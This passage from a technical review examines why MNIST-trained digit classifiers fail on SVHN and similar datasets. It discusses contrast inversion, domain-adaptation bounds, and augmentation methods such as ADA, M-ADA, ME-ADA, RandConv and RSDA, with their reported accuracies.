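French and colleagues never tested flips alone, so this result doesn't prove that flips are the decisive factor. Scaling and offsets also turn the black background into various greys, and the band-pass result suggests that this would help by itself. French and colleagues also picked the ranges to match the intensity variation in SVHN, which is allowed in domain adaptation but not in single-source generalisation.

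Siry, Hémadou and colleagues (2021), in *On the inductive biases of deep domain adaptation*, found a similar jump with a different method. They took a network already trained on photographs and adapted it with Ganin and Lempitsky's method. When they randomised the colours of MNIST digits and backgrounds, accuracy on SVHN rose from 15% to 60%. They too changed the digits and backgrounds together.

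The middle column is more useful here because those networks were trained without SVHN images. Intensity changes raised accuracy from 28.7% to 62.0%, which closes about half of the gap to 97.2%, so the remaining 35 points must have another cause.

### Fonts, clutter and neighbouring digits

*Maximizing Information in Domain-Invariant Representation Improves Transfer Learning* (2023) lists digit shapes unlike handwriting, blurred backgrounds and several digits in one image as further difficulties of SVHN. French and colleagues add the varying size and proportions of the digits. Each of these plausibly makes classification harder. A neighbouring digit, for instance, is made of the same kind of strokes that the network uses to recognise digits.

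None of these papers measures the effects separately. None reports how an MNIST-trained network performs on clean digits with a neighbour on either side, or on printed digits against the same black background. The remaining 35 points therefore combine these effects, and may also include brightness variation that the chosen ranges did not cover.

Most of the accuracy lost on USPS seems to come from differences in the size and position of the digits. In French and colleagues' experiments, a network trained on MNIST scored 82.0% on USPS. Shifting the training digits by up to two pixels raised this to 95.4%, and stretching and slanting them as well raised it to 96.3%. None of the colour controls improved the USPS score, which fits this explanation. The same shifts brought no gain on SVHN, but position may still matter there, because a network that cannot yet recognise a dark stroke on a light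 wall has little to gain from finding it in a new place.

### The worst three changes in a row

Volpi and Murino searched for the combination of image changes that lowers a network's accuracy most, whereas the tests so far use changes that a researcher chose in advance. They used ten ordinary operations from photo software, such as adjusting brightness, contrast or sharpness, adding a constant to the red, green or blue channel, and solarising, which inverts all pixels above a threshold. Counting each operation at its different strengths, they had 211 options and so about 9.4 million ways to apply three in a row.

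Volpi and Murino scored a triple by applying it to 1,000 MNIST test images and measuring the network's accuracy. One search drew 10,000 triples at random and kept the one that gave the lowest accuracy. The other, an evolutionary search, began with ten triples. Over 99 generations, it favoured those that lowered accuracy most, recombined them, and replaced some of their parts at random. It needed only 1,000 evaluations and found triples that lowered accuracy further than the random search did. They ran the same tests on networks trained with the adversarial augmentation of Volpi and colleagues, which adds images altered to be difficult. Accuracies are in per cent, averaged over six networks of each kind.

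| Test images | Standard training | Adversarial augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| random shifts of hue and brightness | 97.9 | 98.0 |
| inverted | 43.6 | 44.8 |
| worst triple from random search | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| worst triple from evolutionary search | 12.2 | 17.7 |

Three ordinary edits can thus bring a nearly perfect classifier close to the 10% expected from guessing. Many combinations do little harm, and fewer than one random triple in a thousand does as much damage as the evolved ones. An average over random edits would therefore miss the weakness almost entirely, as the row for hue and brightness shows. Adversarial augmentation, which keeps the altered images fairly close to the originals, gives hardly any protection. Training on the harmful triples removes most of the weakness.

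The 12% figure needs some caution because Volpi and Murino did not check that people could still read the altered digits. They relied on the operations being mild and admitted that nothing in the search enforces this. For example, solarising with a threshold of 10 on the scale from 0 to 255 turns the white core of a stroke black and leaves the black background unchanged, so only the grey pixels along the edges remain visible. A person can probably read this outline, but that is less certain after two further edits.

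### How inversion looks to a filter

The inversion experiments show that reversed contrast is harmful, and a small calculation shows how. A filter can detect vertical edges by subtracting the left pixel from the right one. After each layer of filters, these networks apply a rectifier, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The calculation slides the filter along a row of eight pixels that crosses a vertical stroke two pixels wide.

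| Step | White stroke on black | Black stroke on white |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, positions 1 to 8 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Filter output, positions 2 to 7 | 0, 1, 1, −1, −1, 0 | 0, −1, −1, 1, 1, 0 |
| After the rectifier | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |

On the white stroke, the filter responds at the left edge. On the black stroke, every output has the opposite sign, so the rectifier zeroes the response at the left edge and passes one at the right edge instead. The later layers therefore receive the signal two pixels to the right of where they received it in training, even though the stroke has not moved.

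For any filter with weights $w$ and constant $b$, the output before the rectifier obeys

$$w\cdot(1-x) + b \;=\; \Big(\sum_i w_i + 2b\Big) - \big(w\cdot x + b\big).$$

The edge filter's weights sum to zero and it has no constant, so the first bracket is zero and only the sign of the response changes. A filter whose weights have a positive sum also responds all over a white background, though it gave no response on a black one. The change in brightness level therefore does harm in addition to the reversed polarity.

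Some of the network's dozens of filters will detect the opposite kind of edge, so it keeps some information about the stroke's position. But its later layers were trained on these signals in only one arrangement, so they process a black 1 on white as two bright regions with a gap between them.

The same equation explains the most extreme result in Hosseini and colleagues' 2018 experiments, in which a classifier with no hidden layers read 0% of inverted digits correctly. This classifier computes each digit's score directly from the pixels. Inverting the image turns each score $s_j$ into a constant for that digit minus $s_j$. The correct digit had the highest score before inversion, so the largest amount is now subtracted from its constant. Fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers read about 8% of inverted digits correctly.

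### What the training images leave open

During training, each weight changes in proportion to its input. In a fully connected network, a corner pixel that is black in every training image always has the value 0, so the weights attached to it keep their random starting values. This does no harm on MNIST, where those weights are always multiplied by zero. In a photo of a house number on a white wall, the corner pixels are no longer zero, and the random weights add noise to every unit they connect to. Convolutional filters avoid this because they apply the same weights everywhere in the image, but the fully connected layers above them have the same problem with any feature that is always zero on MNIST.

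Suppose two classifiers give the same probabilities for every MNIST digit but different ones for every inverted digit. They have the same training loss and the same accuracy on MNIST's test set. Every MNIST image has a bright digit on a background of zeros, so nothing in the data favours a classifier that would also work on images without this pattern.

In 2018, Hosseini and colleagues trained one network design on three versions of the data: ordinary digits only, ordinary digits plus correctly labelled digits with inverted brightness, and ordinary digits plus inverted ones labelled one too high, so that an inverted 3 counted as a 4. All three networks scored 99.5% on ordinary test digits. On inverted digits with their true labels, they scored 28.3%, 99.5% and 0% respectively. The design can evidently represent both a classifier that ignores polarity and one that depends on it completely,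 and accuracy on ordinary digits doesn't show which of them training has produced.

When the training data don't determine how a network treats shifted images, other factors do, such as its architecture and starting weights. One of the 2018 experiments trained a network on letters in both polarities, then on ordinary MNIST digits alone. It read 95.4% of inverted digits correctly, compared with 29.1% for a network that started from random weights. The network had learned to handle inversion from the letters, and training on MNIST did not erase that ability.

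Siry and colleagues report a similar dependence for MNIST-M. They used ResNet-18, a much deeper network than the MNIST-10k one, and classified each MNIST-M digit by a vote among the fifty MNIST digits with the most similar features. Accuracy was 13% when the network was trained on MNIST from random weights, and 56% when it had first been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. ImageNet training was unnecessary in the reverse direction. A ResNet-18 trained on MNIST-M from random weights read 98% of MNIST digits, while one trained on MNIST read 17% of MNIST-M digits. Both sets contain the same handwriting, but in MNIST-M the background and polarity vary while the label stays fixed, so a classifier that depends on either makes errors during training, and training corrects them.

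### Shortcut learning and simplicity bias

Researchers often describe such failures as shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that works on the training data but fails elsewhere. The term only partly fits MNIST. In the textbook case, the misleading cue predicts the label. For example, if most 3s in a version of MNIST are green, a network can lower its loss by using the colour. MNIST's black background doesn't predict the label, because it is the same for all ten digits. Brightness at particular positions does predict the label. On MNIST this brightness is equivalent to shape, and the two differ only when the background is no longer black.

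When a cue predicts most labels but not all, the training set contains counterexamples, and a method can search for them and give them more weight. Every MNIST image has a black background, so the dataset has no counterexamples to that cue. Any remedy has to bring in variation from outside the dataset or build an assumption into the network, as Babaiee and colleagues did.

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to settle on an easier rule when several fit the data. Siry and colleagues illustrate it with a test on small photographs of ten kinds of object. They turned one of ten pixels in the upper left corner of each photograph grey and trained a network to identify which one. In the training images, the grey pixel's position always matched the kind of object, so it was in one place for all the aeroplanes and another for all the cats. The network could therefore get every training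 answer right using either the pixel or the object. In the test images, the pixel's position was unrelated to the object, and only the pixel reliably gave the right answer.

A network with random starting weights scored 95% in the test, so it had learned the pixel and largely ignored the aeroplanes and cats. A network already trained on photographs did worse, though still reasonably well. Its starting weights made objects easy to detect and filtered out single pixels. Which rule is easiest to learn therefore depends on the network's starting weights as well as on the data. Siry and colleagues call the experiment purposely extreme, and it used photographs, so it shows that the bias exists but not how much of the lost accuracy on SVHN comes from it.

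The closest evidence on digits comes from the experiment with inverted letters. Training on a few dozen of them made the network worse, because it could easily fit those examples with the rule that a white background means a letter. With thousands, the network learned to recognise shapes in both polarities. One explanation is that, with enough inverted letters, shared shape features fit the data more easily than separate rules for light and dark backgrounds. Hosseini and colleagues did not test this directly.

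### What the theory allows

The standard bound on the error on a shifted set is usually called the Ben-David bound, after the first author of the 2010 paper that *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* cites for it. Let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ be the error rate of a classifier $h$ on the source distribution $S$, and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ its error rate on the shifted distribution $T$. Then

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + C.$$

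The distance in the middle compares how often two classifiers disagree on the two distributions:

$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) = 2 \sup_{h_1,h_2\in\mathcal{H}} \Big| P_S[h_1 \neq h_2] - P_T[h_1 \neq h_2] \Big|$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of all classifiers the network could represent, and the supremum is the largest difference over all pairs of them. The distance is therefore large if some pair agrees on nearly all MNIST digits but disagrees on most of the shifted ones.

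The proof takes a few lines. Let $h^*$ be the classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ with the lowest total error on both distributions.

1. If $h$ is wrong on a shifted image, then either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree. So $\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + P_T[h \neq h^*]$.
2. By the definition of the distance, $P_T[h \neq h^*] \le P_S[h \neq h^*] + \tfrac{1}{2} d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T)$.
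3. If $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on a source image, at least one of them is wrong. So $P_S[h \neq h^*] \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$.

Putting these together gives the bound, with $C = \varepsilon_S(h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h^*)$.

We can calculate a minimum value for the bound on inverted MNIST from two of Hosseini and colleagues' three networks. One scored 99.5% on inverted digits and the other scored 0%. Each is wrong on 0.5% of ordinary digits, so they disagree on at most 1% of those. They disagree on at least 99.5% of inverted digits, because the second is wrong whenever the first is right. The distance is therefore at least $2 \times (0.995 - 0.01) = 1.97$, out of a maximum of 2. For any network with a 0.5% error on ordinary digits, adding half this distance to the error gives a bound of at least $0.005 + 0.985 = 0.99$.

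The bound limits the error only to about 99%, so it rules out almost nothing. Hosseini and colleagues found accuracies of 0%, 28.3% and 99.5% on inverted digits, all of which are compatible with it. The constant $C$ adds little to the bound, since the network that reads both polarities has a total error of about 1%. The theory permits a collapse in accuracy because the network can represent classifiers that agree on the training digits but disagree on other images. It does not predict the size of the collapse, because the distance depends on the worst pair of classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$, not on the classifier that training produces.

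For real shifted sets, even the calculation is impractical because the distance requires images from $T$ and, as Siry and colleagues point out, $C$ also requires their labels. They also question a common assumption in this theory that an image has the same label probabilities in both domains. No image belongs to both MNIST and SVHN, so the assumption does not restrict how a classifier trained on one should treat the other.

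A smaller distance between feature distributions does not always mean a smaller error. Siry and colleagues made two versions of MNIST that differed only in how common each digit was. Standard training on one version gave 99% accuracy on the other, but Ganin and Lempitsky's method gave 67% because matching the overall feature distributions forced some digits to line up with the wrong class.

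## Does training on worst-case versions of the digits help?

Adversarial data augmentation makes new training images from the old ones to supply variety that MNIST lacks. It changes each digit in the direction that most raises the network's loss and keeps the label. Volpi and colleagues introduced the method in 2018, and later papers call it ADA or GUD. It raises average accuracy on the four shifted sets by a few percentage points. Its successors M-ADA and ME-ADA raise it more, but networks trained with any of the three still misclassify more than half of the SVHN images.

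### The worst-case objective

Instead of the average loss on the source distribution $P_0$, ADA aims to lower the loss on the worst distribution within a distance $\rho$ of it:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{P:\,D(P,P_0)\le\rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell(\theta;(X,Y))\big]$$

$\theta$ denotes the network's weights, and the supremum is the highest expected loss over all distributions $P$ in the region. If this value is low, the network has a low expected loss on every distribution in the region, which is what the method is meant to guarantee.

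The distance $D$ is a Wasserstein distance, the lowest average cost of turning one collection of images into another. Changing an image $x$ with label $y$ into $x'$ with label $y'$ costs

$$c_\theta = \tfrac12\,\|g(x)-g(x')\|^2 + \infty\cdot\mathbb{I}(y\neq y'),$$

where $g(x)$ is the list of values in the network's last hidden layer. The infinite cost forbids any change of label.

Nobody can search through all distributions, so Volpi and colleagues replace the fixed limit with a penalty:

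$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{P} \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell(\theta;(X,Y))\big] - \gamma\, D_\theta(P,P_0)\Big\}$$

A large $\gamma$ makes distance expensive and so corresponds to a small $\rho$. The penalty form also breaks the problem into one search per image, because the supremum equals the average over source images of

$$\phi_\gamma(x_0,y_0) = \sup_x \Big\{\ell(\theta;(x,y_0)) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,\|g(x)-g(x_0)\|^2\Big\}.$$

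The search for the worst distribution thus becomes a search for the worst version of each digit.

### One digit through the loop

Take a handwritten 7 from the training set. With the settings that Volpi and colleagues used for digits, the procedure runs as follows.

1. The network trains for 100 steps of 32 images. That makes 3,200 images, less than a third of one pass through the data.
2. The program freezes the weights, copies the 7 and calculates how each of the copy's 3,072 pixel values affects the loss. It then moves every pixel in the direction that raises the loss minus the penalty.
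3. It repeats this 15 times. The penalty is zero at the start, when the copy still has the original's features, and grows as the features move.
4. The altered copy joins the training set, still labelled 7, along with altered copies of the other digits.
5. The network trains for another 100 steps on the larger set, and the program makes new copies that are hard for the updated network. Some of these start from digits it has already altered, so changes can build up from round to round.
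6. After $K$ rounds, at most four in the experiments, the network trains on the whole collection.

Nothing checks that the altered image still looks like a 7. *Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source* (Peng, Qiao and Zhao, 2021), an extended account of M-ADA, assumes that the label stays correct if the steps are small.

The gradient of the loss shows which way the features move. If $w_j$ are the final layer's weights for digit $j$ and $z$ is the list of features, then

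$$\nabla_z \ell = -w_y + \sum_j p_j w_j.$$

Suppose the network sees an image of a 7 and assigns a probability of 0.9 to 7, 0.08 to 1 and 0.02 to 9. The gradient is then $-0.1\,w_7 + 0.08\,w_1 + 0.02\,w_9$, so the features move away from the pattern for 7 and mainly towards the pattern for 1. Over a short move, the loss grows in proportion to the distance and the penalty grows with the square of the distance, so the best move is the gradient divided by $\gamma$.

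If the network assigns 99.9% probability to 7, the gradient is only about a hundredth as large. Digits that the network classifies with near certainty therefore hardly change at first, and most MNIST digits fall into this group once training is well under way.

### Why measure distance in features?

Inverting the colours of a 3 moves it further from the original in pixel distance than turning it into an 8, because inversion changes almost every pixel while an 8 needs only a few extra strokes. Volpi and colleagues wanted changes such as adding colour to a grey digit to count as small, and they expected a network's features to reflect meaning better than pixels do. In a test with one round of augmentation, limiting the distance between original and altered images in features gave higher accuracy on shifted sets than limiting it in pixels.

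But the features come from the same network that fails on shifted digits. If it classifies a 3 correctly and misclassifies the inverted 3, the two images must have different values in its last hidden layer. The penalty therefore discourages some of the changes that the network most needs to learn. Feature distance is a good measure of meaning only once the network ignores brightness and background.

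The published results also raise doubts about how much the penalty matters. Volpi and colleagues varied $\gamma$ from $10^{-6}$, where there is practically no penalty, to $10^4$. After four rounds, accuracy stayed between 30.4% and 34.6% on SVHN and between 56.7% and 60.1% on MNIST-M, with no clear trend in either. They welcome this stability because nobody can tune $\gamma$ properly without shifted images. But it also suggests that the number and size of the gradient steps limit how far the digits move, and that the radius $\rho$ in the theory has little effect.

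Because the right $\gamma$ is unknown, Volpi and colleagues also trained seven networks with values from 1 down to $10^{-6}$. For each test image, they used the answer of the network with the highest softmax probability. Qiao and colleagues report an average accuracy of 55.8% for this ensemble, against 54.6% for a single network. The ensemble needs seven times the memory and computing time. Softmax probability is a rough guide to which network is right, since a network can give a wrong answer high probability when an image is unlike any in its training set.

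### M-ADA: a reward for looking unlike MNIST

Qiao and colleagues argue that ADA's feature penalty keeps the new digits too close to MNIST. Their method, M-ADA, adds a reward for unfamiliar images, which it gets from an autoencoder. This is a network that compresses an image into a short code, here 20 numbers, and rebuilds the image from it. An autoencoder trained on MNIST rebuilds MNIST digits well and other images badly, so its error measures how unfamiliar an image is. The gradient steps now increase

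$$\ell(\theta;x^+) \;-\; \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,\|g(x^+)-g(x)\|^2 \;+\; \beta\,\|x^+-V(x^+)\|^2,$$

where $x^+$ is the altered digit and $V(x^+)$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The last term pushes the pixels away from MNIST while the middle term pulls the features back. After each round, the autoencoder trains on the new digits as well. They become familiar to it, and the next round earns a reward only for different changes.

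M-ADA also changes how the network learns from the altered digits. It uses meta-learning, which here means judging a training step on one set of images by its effect on others. The program takes a trial step on MNIST, from weights $\theta$ to $\hat\theta$, and measures the loss of $\hat\theta$ on each altered set $S_k^+$. It then updates the original weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\Big[L(\theta;S) + \sum_{k} L(\hat\theta;S_k^+)\Big]$$

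Here $S$ is MNIST and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The sum favours steps on MNIST that also help on the altered digits. Peng and colleagues keep the plain MNIST loss in the formula so that accuracy does not drop when the altered digits are far from MNIST.

Qiao and colleagues removed one component at a time and measured average accuracy on the four shifted sets.

| Version of M-ADA | Average accuracy (%) |
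|---|---|
| complete | 59.5 |
| without the feature penalty | 58.7 |
| without meta-learning | 58.6 |
| without the autoencoder reward | 55.4 |

The autoencoder reward matters most. It raised the Wasserstein distance between MNIST and the altered digits from 0.032 to 0.078. Rewarding plain pixel distance from the original digit gave an average accuracy of only 55.7%, so distance alone is not enough. Removing the feature penalty lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, even though that penalty defines the region where the worst-case guarantee applies. The table gives no standard deviations, so a difference this small could be due to chance.

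Moving the digits further helps only up to a point. Accuracy peaked at three rounds and fell with more, and it dropped slightly when $\beta$ exceeded 2,000. Peng and colleagues explain that digits altered too heavily may lose their meaning. Qiao and colleagues chose both settings by the highest accuracy, apparently on the shifted sets, which would be test-domain selection.

### ME-ADA: digits that leave the network undecided

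Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Data Augmentation for Improved Generalization and Robustness*, keep ADA's loop and add one term to the gradient steps, the entropy of the network's answer:

$$h(x) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

Entropy $h$ is 0 when the network is certain and about 2.30 when it gives all ten digits equal probability. The steps now increase the loss plus $\beta h$ minus the feature penalty, with $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 1$.

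The entropy term is most useful where ADA is weak. If only two digits are in contention and the network gives the right one a probability of 0.999, the entropy term pushes the scores about 70 times as hard as the loss does. Its push fades as the odds approach even and reverses once the network favours the wrong digit, so the term favours ambiguous images over confidently misread ones.

Zhao and colleagues derive the term from the information bottleneck, the idea that good features keep only the information about an image that is needed for its label. They look for altered images that the network cannot compress in this way, meaning that the mutual information $I(X;Z)$ between image $X$ and features $Z$ is high. This quantity is too hard to compute, so they use a lower bound:

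$$I(X;Z) \;\ge\; I(X;\hat Y) \;=\; H(\hat Y) - H(\hat Y\mid X) \;=\; H(\hat Y)$$

The inequality holds because the network computes its answer $\hat Y$ from the features alone. The term $H(\hat Y \mid X)$ is zero because a fixed network always gives the same answer to the same image. Zhao and colleagues then approximate $H(\hat Y)$, the entropy of the answers over the whole dataset, by the average of $h(x)$ over the images.

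That approximation is poor. For a network that predicts each of the ten digits equally often and with near certainty, $H(\hat Y)$ is about 2.30 and the average of $h(x)$ is about 0. The average is still a lower bound when $H(\hat Y)$ is calculated from the averaged softmax probabilities, but the derivation is weak support for ME-ADA, and the case for it depends on its results.

A variant uses a Bayesian network, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight. The variant averages the entropy over several draws of the weights, which should measure the network's uncertainty better.

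### Accuracy on the four shifted sets

The first three rows come from Qiao and colleagues, and the ME-ADA rows from Zhao and colleagues. All figures are per cent.

| Method | MNIST-M | SVHN | SYNTH | USPS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 52.72 | 27.83 | 39.65 | 76.94 | 49.29 |
| ADA (GUD) | 60.41 | 35.51 | 45.32 | 77.26 | 54.62 |
| M-ADA | 67.94 | 42.55 | 48.95 | 78.53 | 59.49 |
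| ME-ADA | 63.98 | 42.00 | 49.80 | 79.10 | 58.72 |
| ME-ADA, Bayesian network | 63.27 | 42.56 | 50.39 | 81.04 | 59.32 |

The 2026 comparison by Heidari and colleagues gives 63.3, 42.6, 50.4 and 81.0 for ME-ADA, but these are the rounded figures for the Bayesian variant, not the plain method.

All the methods beat standard training on the three coloured sets, but how much depends on the baseline. In Zhao and colleagues' own runs, standard training averaged 52.9% and ADA 55.5%. By those figures, ADA gains 2.6 points instead of 5.3, and plain ME-ADA gains 5.8 instead of 9.4. The scores in the ADA row above are also slightly higher on each coloured set than the best of the 44 combinations of $\gamma$ and $K$ that Volpi and colleagues published.

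M-ADA does best on MNIST-M, where it gains 15 points over standard training but still misclassifies almost a third of the digits. On SVHN, no method in the table reaches 43% accuracy.

Volpi and colleagues also compared ADA with ADDA, a domain adaptation method. ADA came close to ADDA on MNIST-M and beat it on SYNTH without using any images from those sets, but ADDA was clearly better on USPS. The comparison has no result for SVHN because ADDA's training did not converge there.

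### What the gradient steps do not reach

The guarantee covers distributions near MNIST, and nobody can tell during training whether SVHN is one of them. It also assumes that the program finds the worst version of each digit, but when the network is not linear, the bad version it finds in fifteen gradient steps may be far from the worst.

Such steps miss inverted digits, for example. If a white digit on black fades gradually into its negative, it passes through an even grey in which the digit disappears. Gradient ascent changes whichever pixels raise the loss fastest, and nothing makes it turn the whole background white while keeping the stroke in one piece. Nor does anything make it add a brick wall or a neighbouring house number. In Volpi and Murino's tests, networks trained with ADA read 44.8% of inverted digits correctly, barely more than networks given standard training. They would have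 read far more if the loop had produced many inverted digits.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2021) make a more direct comparison in *Neuron Coverage-Guided Domain Generalization*. They added a brightness-reversed copy of each MNIST digit and trained the same kind of network with and without the adversarial methods. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on the four shifted sets.

| Training method | Original digits only | With reversed copies |
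|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 49.3 | 69.4 |
| ADA | 54.6 | 71.5 |
| M-ADA | 59.5 | 72.0 |

Adding the reversed copies to the training set, a fixed change that needs no gradient steps, gains 20 points, about twice M-ADA's gain and nearly four times ADA's. Once those copies are included, the adversarial methods add only two or three points. The left column matches the figures of Qiao and colleagues, so the two columns probably come from separate experiments, but that can't explain a 20-point gap.

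The comparison is slightly unfair, because a person who adds reversed copies already suspects that some test digits will be darker than their background, and ADA doesn't use that information. Still, the result shows that ADA's search does not find a simple change with a large effect.

Worst-case training can do much better when it searches over a different kind of change. *AdvST* (2023) applies ordinary image transformations to the digits and adjusts their settings adversarially, instead of altering each pixel separately. Its version with an entropy term averages 80.0% on the four sets. This suggests that ADA's main limitation is the kind of change it can make, although the score doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the transformations themselves and how much from choosing their worst settings.

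### Near and far shifted sets

Volpi and colleagues found that ADA lowered accuracy on USPS. Standard training scored 78.9%, and all 44 combinations of $\gamma$ and $K$ scored lower, averaging 77.5%. They explain that USPS is so similar to MNIST that the worst-case search never explores images like it. When their ensemble also failed to help on USPS, they suggested a trade-off between accuracy on datasets near the training data and on those further away.

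ADA's drop on USPS is small, and later experiments don't reproduce it. In Qiao and colleagues' table, ADA is 0.3 points above standard training on USPS. In Zhao and colleagues' table, ADA is 0.5 points above standard training and plain ME-ADA is 0.8 points below it, but both differences are smaller than the standard deviations.

Two other methods that Qiao and colleagues tested, CCSA and d-SNE, provide better evidence of a trade-off. Both train the network to give images of the same digit similar features. CCSA raised accuracy on USPS from 76.9% to 83.7%, and d-SNE raised it to 93.2%, but both scored between 1.6 and 3.4 points below standard training on each of the coloured sets.

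Other methods improve accuracy on both kinds of set. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, adding reversed copies raised accuracy to 90.9% on USPS and 54.2% on SVHN. *AdvST* reached 95.4% and 66.7% with its entropy term. ADA may do poorly on USPS because its search adjusts pixels one by one, and so is unlikely to produce the small shifts of whole digits that helped so much in French and colleagues' experiments. That does not explain why reversed copies help on USPS, where the digits are light on dark, as in MNIST.

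## Does randomising the look of the digits help more?

A random change to the whole image can reverse a digit's contrast in one step, which ADA's pixel-by-pixel search almost never does. Methods based on such changes average between 63% and 83% accuracy on the four shifted sets, while ADA, M-ADA and ME-ADA average below 60%.

### Random filters

The simplest of these methods is RandConv, from *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*. It passes training digits through a convolution with random weights and keeps their labels. For each digit, the program does the following:

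1. It picks a filter size $k$ at random from 1, 3, 5 and 7.
2. It draws the filter weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/(3k^2)$. Each of the three output channels has its own filter, which covers all three input channels.
3. It slides the filters across the digit. The three outputs form a new colour image of the same size.
4. In one variant, it uses the new image half of the time and the original digit otherwise. In the other, it always blends the two as $\alpha I + (1-\alpha) I'$, where $I$ is the original, $I'$ is the new image and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1.
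5. It repeats these steps until it has three versions of the digit, and the network computes its ten probabilities for each.

The loss is the usual cross-entropy for the first version plus a penalty for disagreement among the three:

$$\lambda \sum_{j=1}^{3} \mathrm{KL}\big(\hat y^{\,j}\,\|\,\bar y\big)$$

Here $\hat y^{\,j}$ is the list of probabilities for version $j$, and $\bar y$ is the average of the three lists. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists are identical and grows as they become more different. The weight $\lambda$ is 10. The random filters are used only during training, and the network receives test images unaltered.

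### What a random filter does to a grey digit

The random recolouring that raised accuracy so much on MNIST-M and SVHN is RandConv with a 1 by 1 filter. For a grey pixel, with value $x$ in all three input channels, output channel $c$ is

$$w_{c1}x + w_{c2}x + w_{c3}x = s_c\,x, \qquad s_c = w_{c1}+w_{c2}+w_{c3}.$$

Each weight has mean 0 and variance 1/3. The variances of independent numbers add, so $s_c$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If the stroke has value $a$ and the background $b$, the filter changes their contrast from $a-b$ to $s_c(a-b)$. The distribution of $s_c$ is symmetric around zero, so polarity reverses in a given channel half the time.

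The three channels have independent weights. All three keep their polarity in one eighth of draws, all three reverse in another eighth, and the rest give a mixture. With $s = (0.9, -0.6, 0.2)$, for example, the stroke is brighter than its background in red, darker in green and slightly brighter in blue. MNIST-M strokes can be mixed in the same way.

The contrast also varies in strength. In about 8% of draws $s_c$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so the digit almost disappears from that channel. A 1 by 1 filter changes only the polarity, contrast and colour of a grey digit. It adds no texture, although the paper presents RandConv as a way to randomise texture.

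It also keeps the digit's shape exactly, because it multiplies the difference between any two pixels by the same factor. For larger filters, the random-convolutions paper proves an approximate version of this, using the ratio of the distance between two image patches after filtering to the distance before. If the weights have variance 1, the square of this ratio follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, one for each output channel. Among 1,000 patches, all the ratios lie between 0.01 and 5.8 with high probability, a range too wide to guarantee much. In a simulation on real images, the middle 80% of ratios fell between 0.56 and 2.87, which allows one pair of patches to end up five times as far apart as another pair that started equally far apart.

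Digits are small enough that this distortion can obscure their shape. In a digit about 23 pixels tall, a 7 by 7 filter spreads a three-pixel-wide stroke over nine pixels, so the loops of an 8 can run together.

### Which part of RandConv does the work?

The table adds the parts of RandConv one at a time. Accuracies are in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Training images | MNIST-M | SVHN | SYNTH | USPS | Average |
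|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original digits only | 58.9 | 33.4 | 42.4 | 79.3 | 53.5 |
| 1 by 1 filters on a tenth of the images | 83.5 | 53.7 | 59.2 | 80.4 | 69.2 |
| 1 by 1 filters on half | 85.2 | 56.0 | 61.1 | 80.3 | 70.6 |
| filters up to 7 by 7 on half | 86.1 | 54.9 | 62.8 | 81.6 | 71.3 |
| the same, with the disagreement penalty | 87.7 | 55.0 | 63.4 | 82.1 | 72.0 |
| blended images, with the penalty | 87.8 | 57.5 | 62.9 | 83.4 | 72.9 |
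| the same, with ordinary augmentation | 87.9 | 62.1 | 63.9 | 84.4 | 74.6 |

Recolouring one image in ten raises accuracy by almost 16 points. Larger filters, blending and the penalty together add fewer than four more, and the differences between neighbouring rows are often no larger than the variation between runs. On ordinary MNIST digits, the method does not lower accuracy, which is 98.9% with blending and 98.4% without RandConv.

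The full method beats M-ADA by 13 points on average. The paper's text gives the lead as 17%, which does not match its table. Most of the lead comes from randomising polarity, contrast and colour, which fits the earlier evidence that reversed contrast causes much of the failure.

Larger filters don't help on SVHN. One likely reason is that a filter of any size turns a uniform background into another uniform background. Away from the digit, a RandConv image has no more edges than an MNIST image, so the network still never trains on edges that aren't part of the digit.

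### Ordinary edits, at random or at their worst

Volpi and Murino searched for the sequence of three photo-software edits that reduces a classifier's accuracy the most. They also used this search in training, a method they call random search data augmentation (RSDA).

1. Start with a list of transformations that contains only "no change".
2. Train for 10,000 steps, altering each image with an entry picked at random from the list.
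3. Try 100 random triples of edits on 1,000 training images, and add to the list the triple that lowers accuracy most.
4. Repeat the last two steps a hundred times, then continue training on the full list.

The search uses only MNIST images, so it meets the single-source rule. A variant, ESDA, replaces the random search with the evolutionary search. RDA is the useful control, as it applies random triples throughout training without a search. The table gives percentage accuracy over six runs.

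| Test images | Standard training | RDA | RSDA | ESDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inverted MNIST | 43.6 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| worst triple from evolutionary search | 12.2 | 92.7 | 97.9 | 97.7 |
| MNIST-M | 59.0 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.6 |
| SVHN | 36.5 | 39.5 | 47.4 | 48.9 |
| SYNTH | 47.7 | 60.3 | 62.0 | 62.2 |
| USPS | 81.2 | 83.2 | 83.1 | 84.0 |

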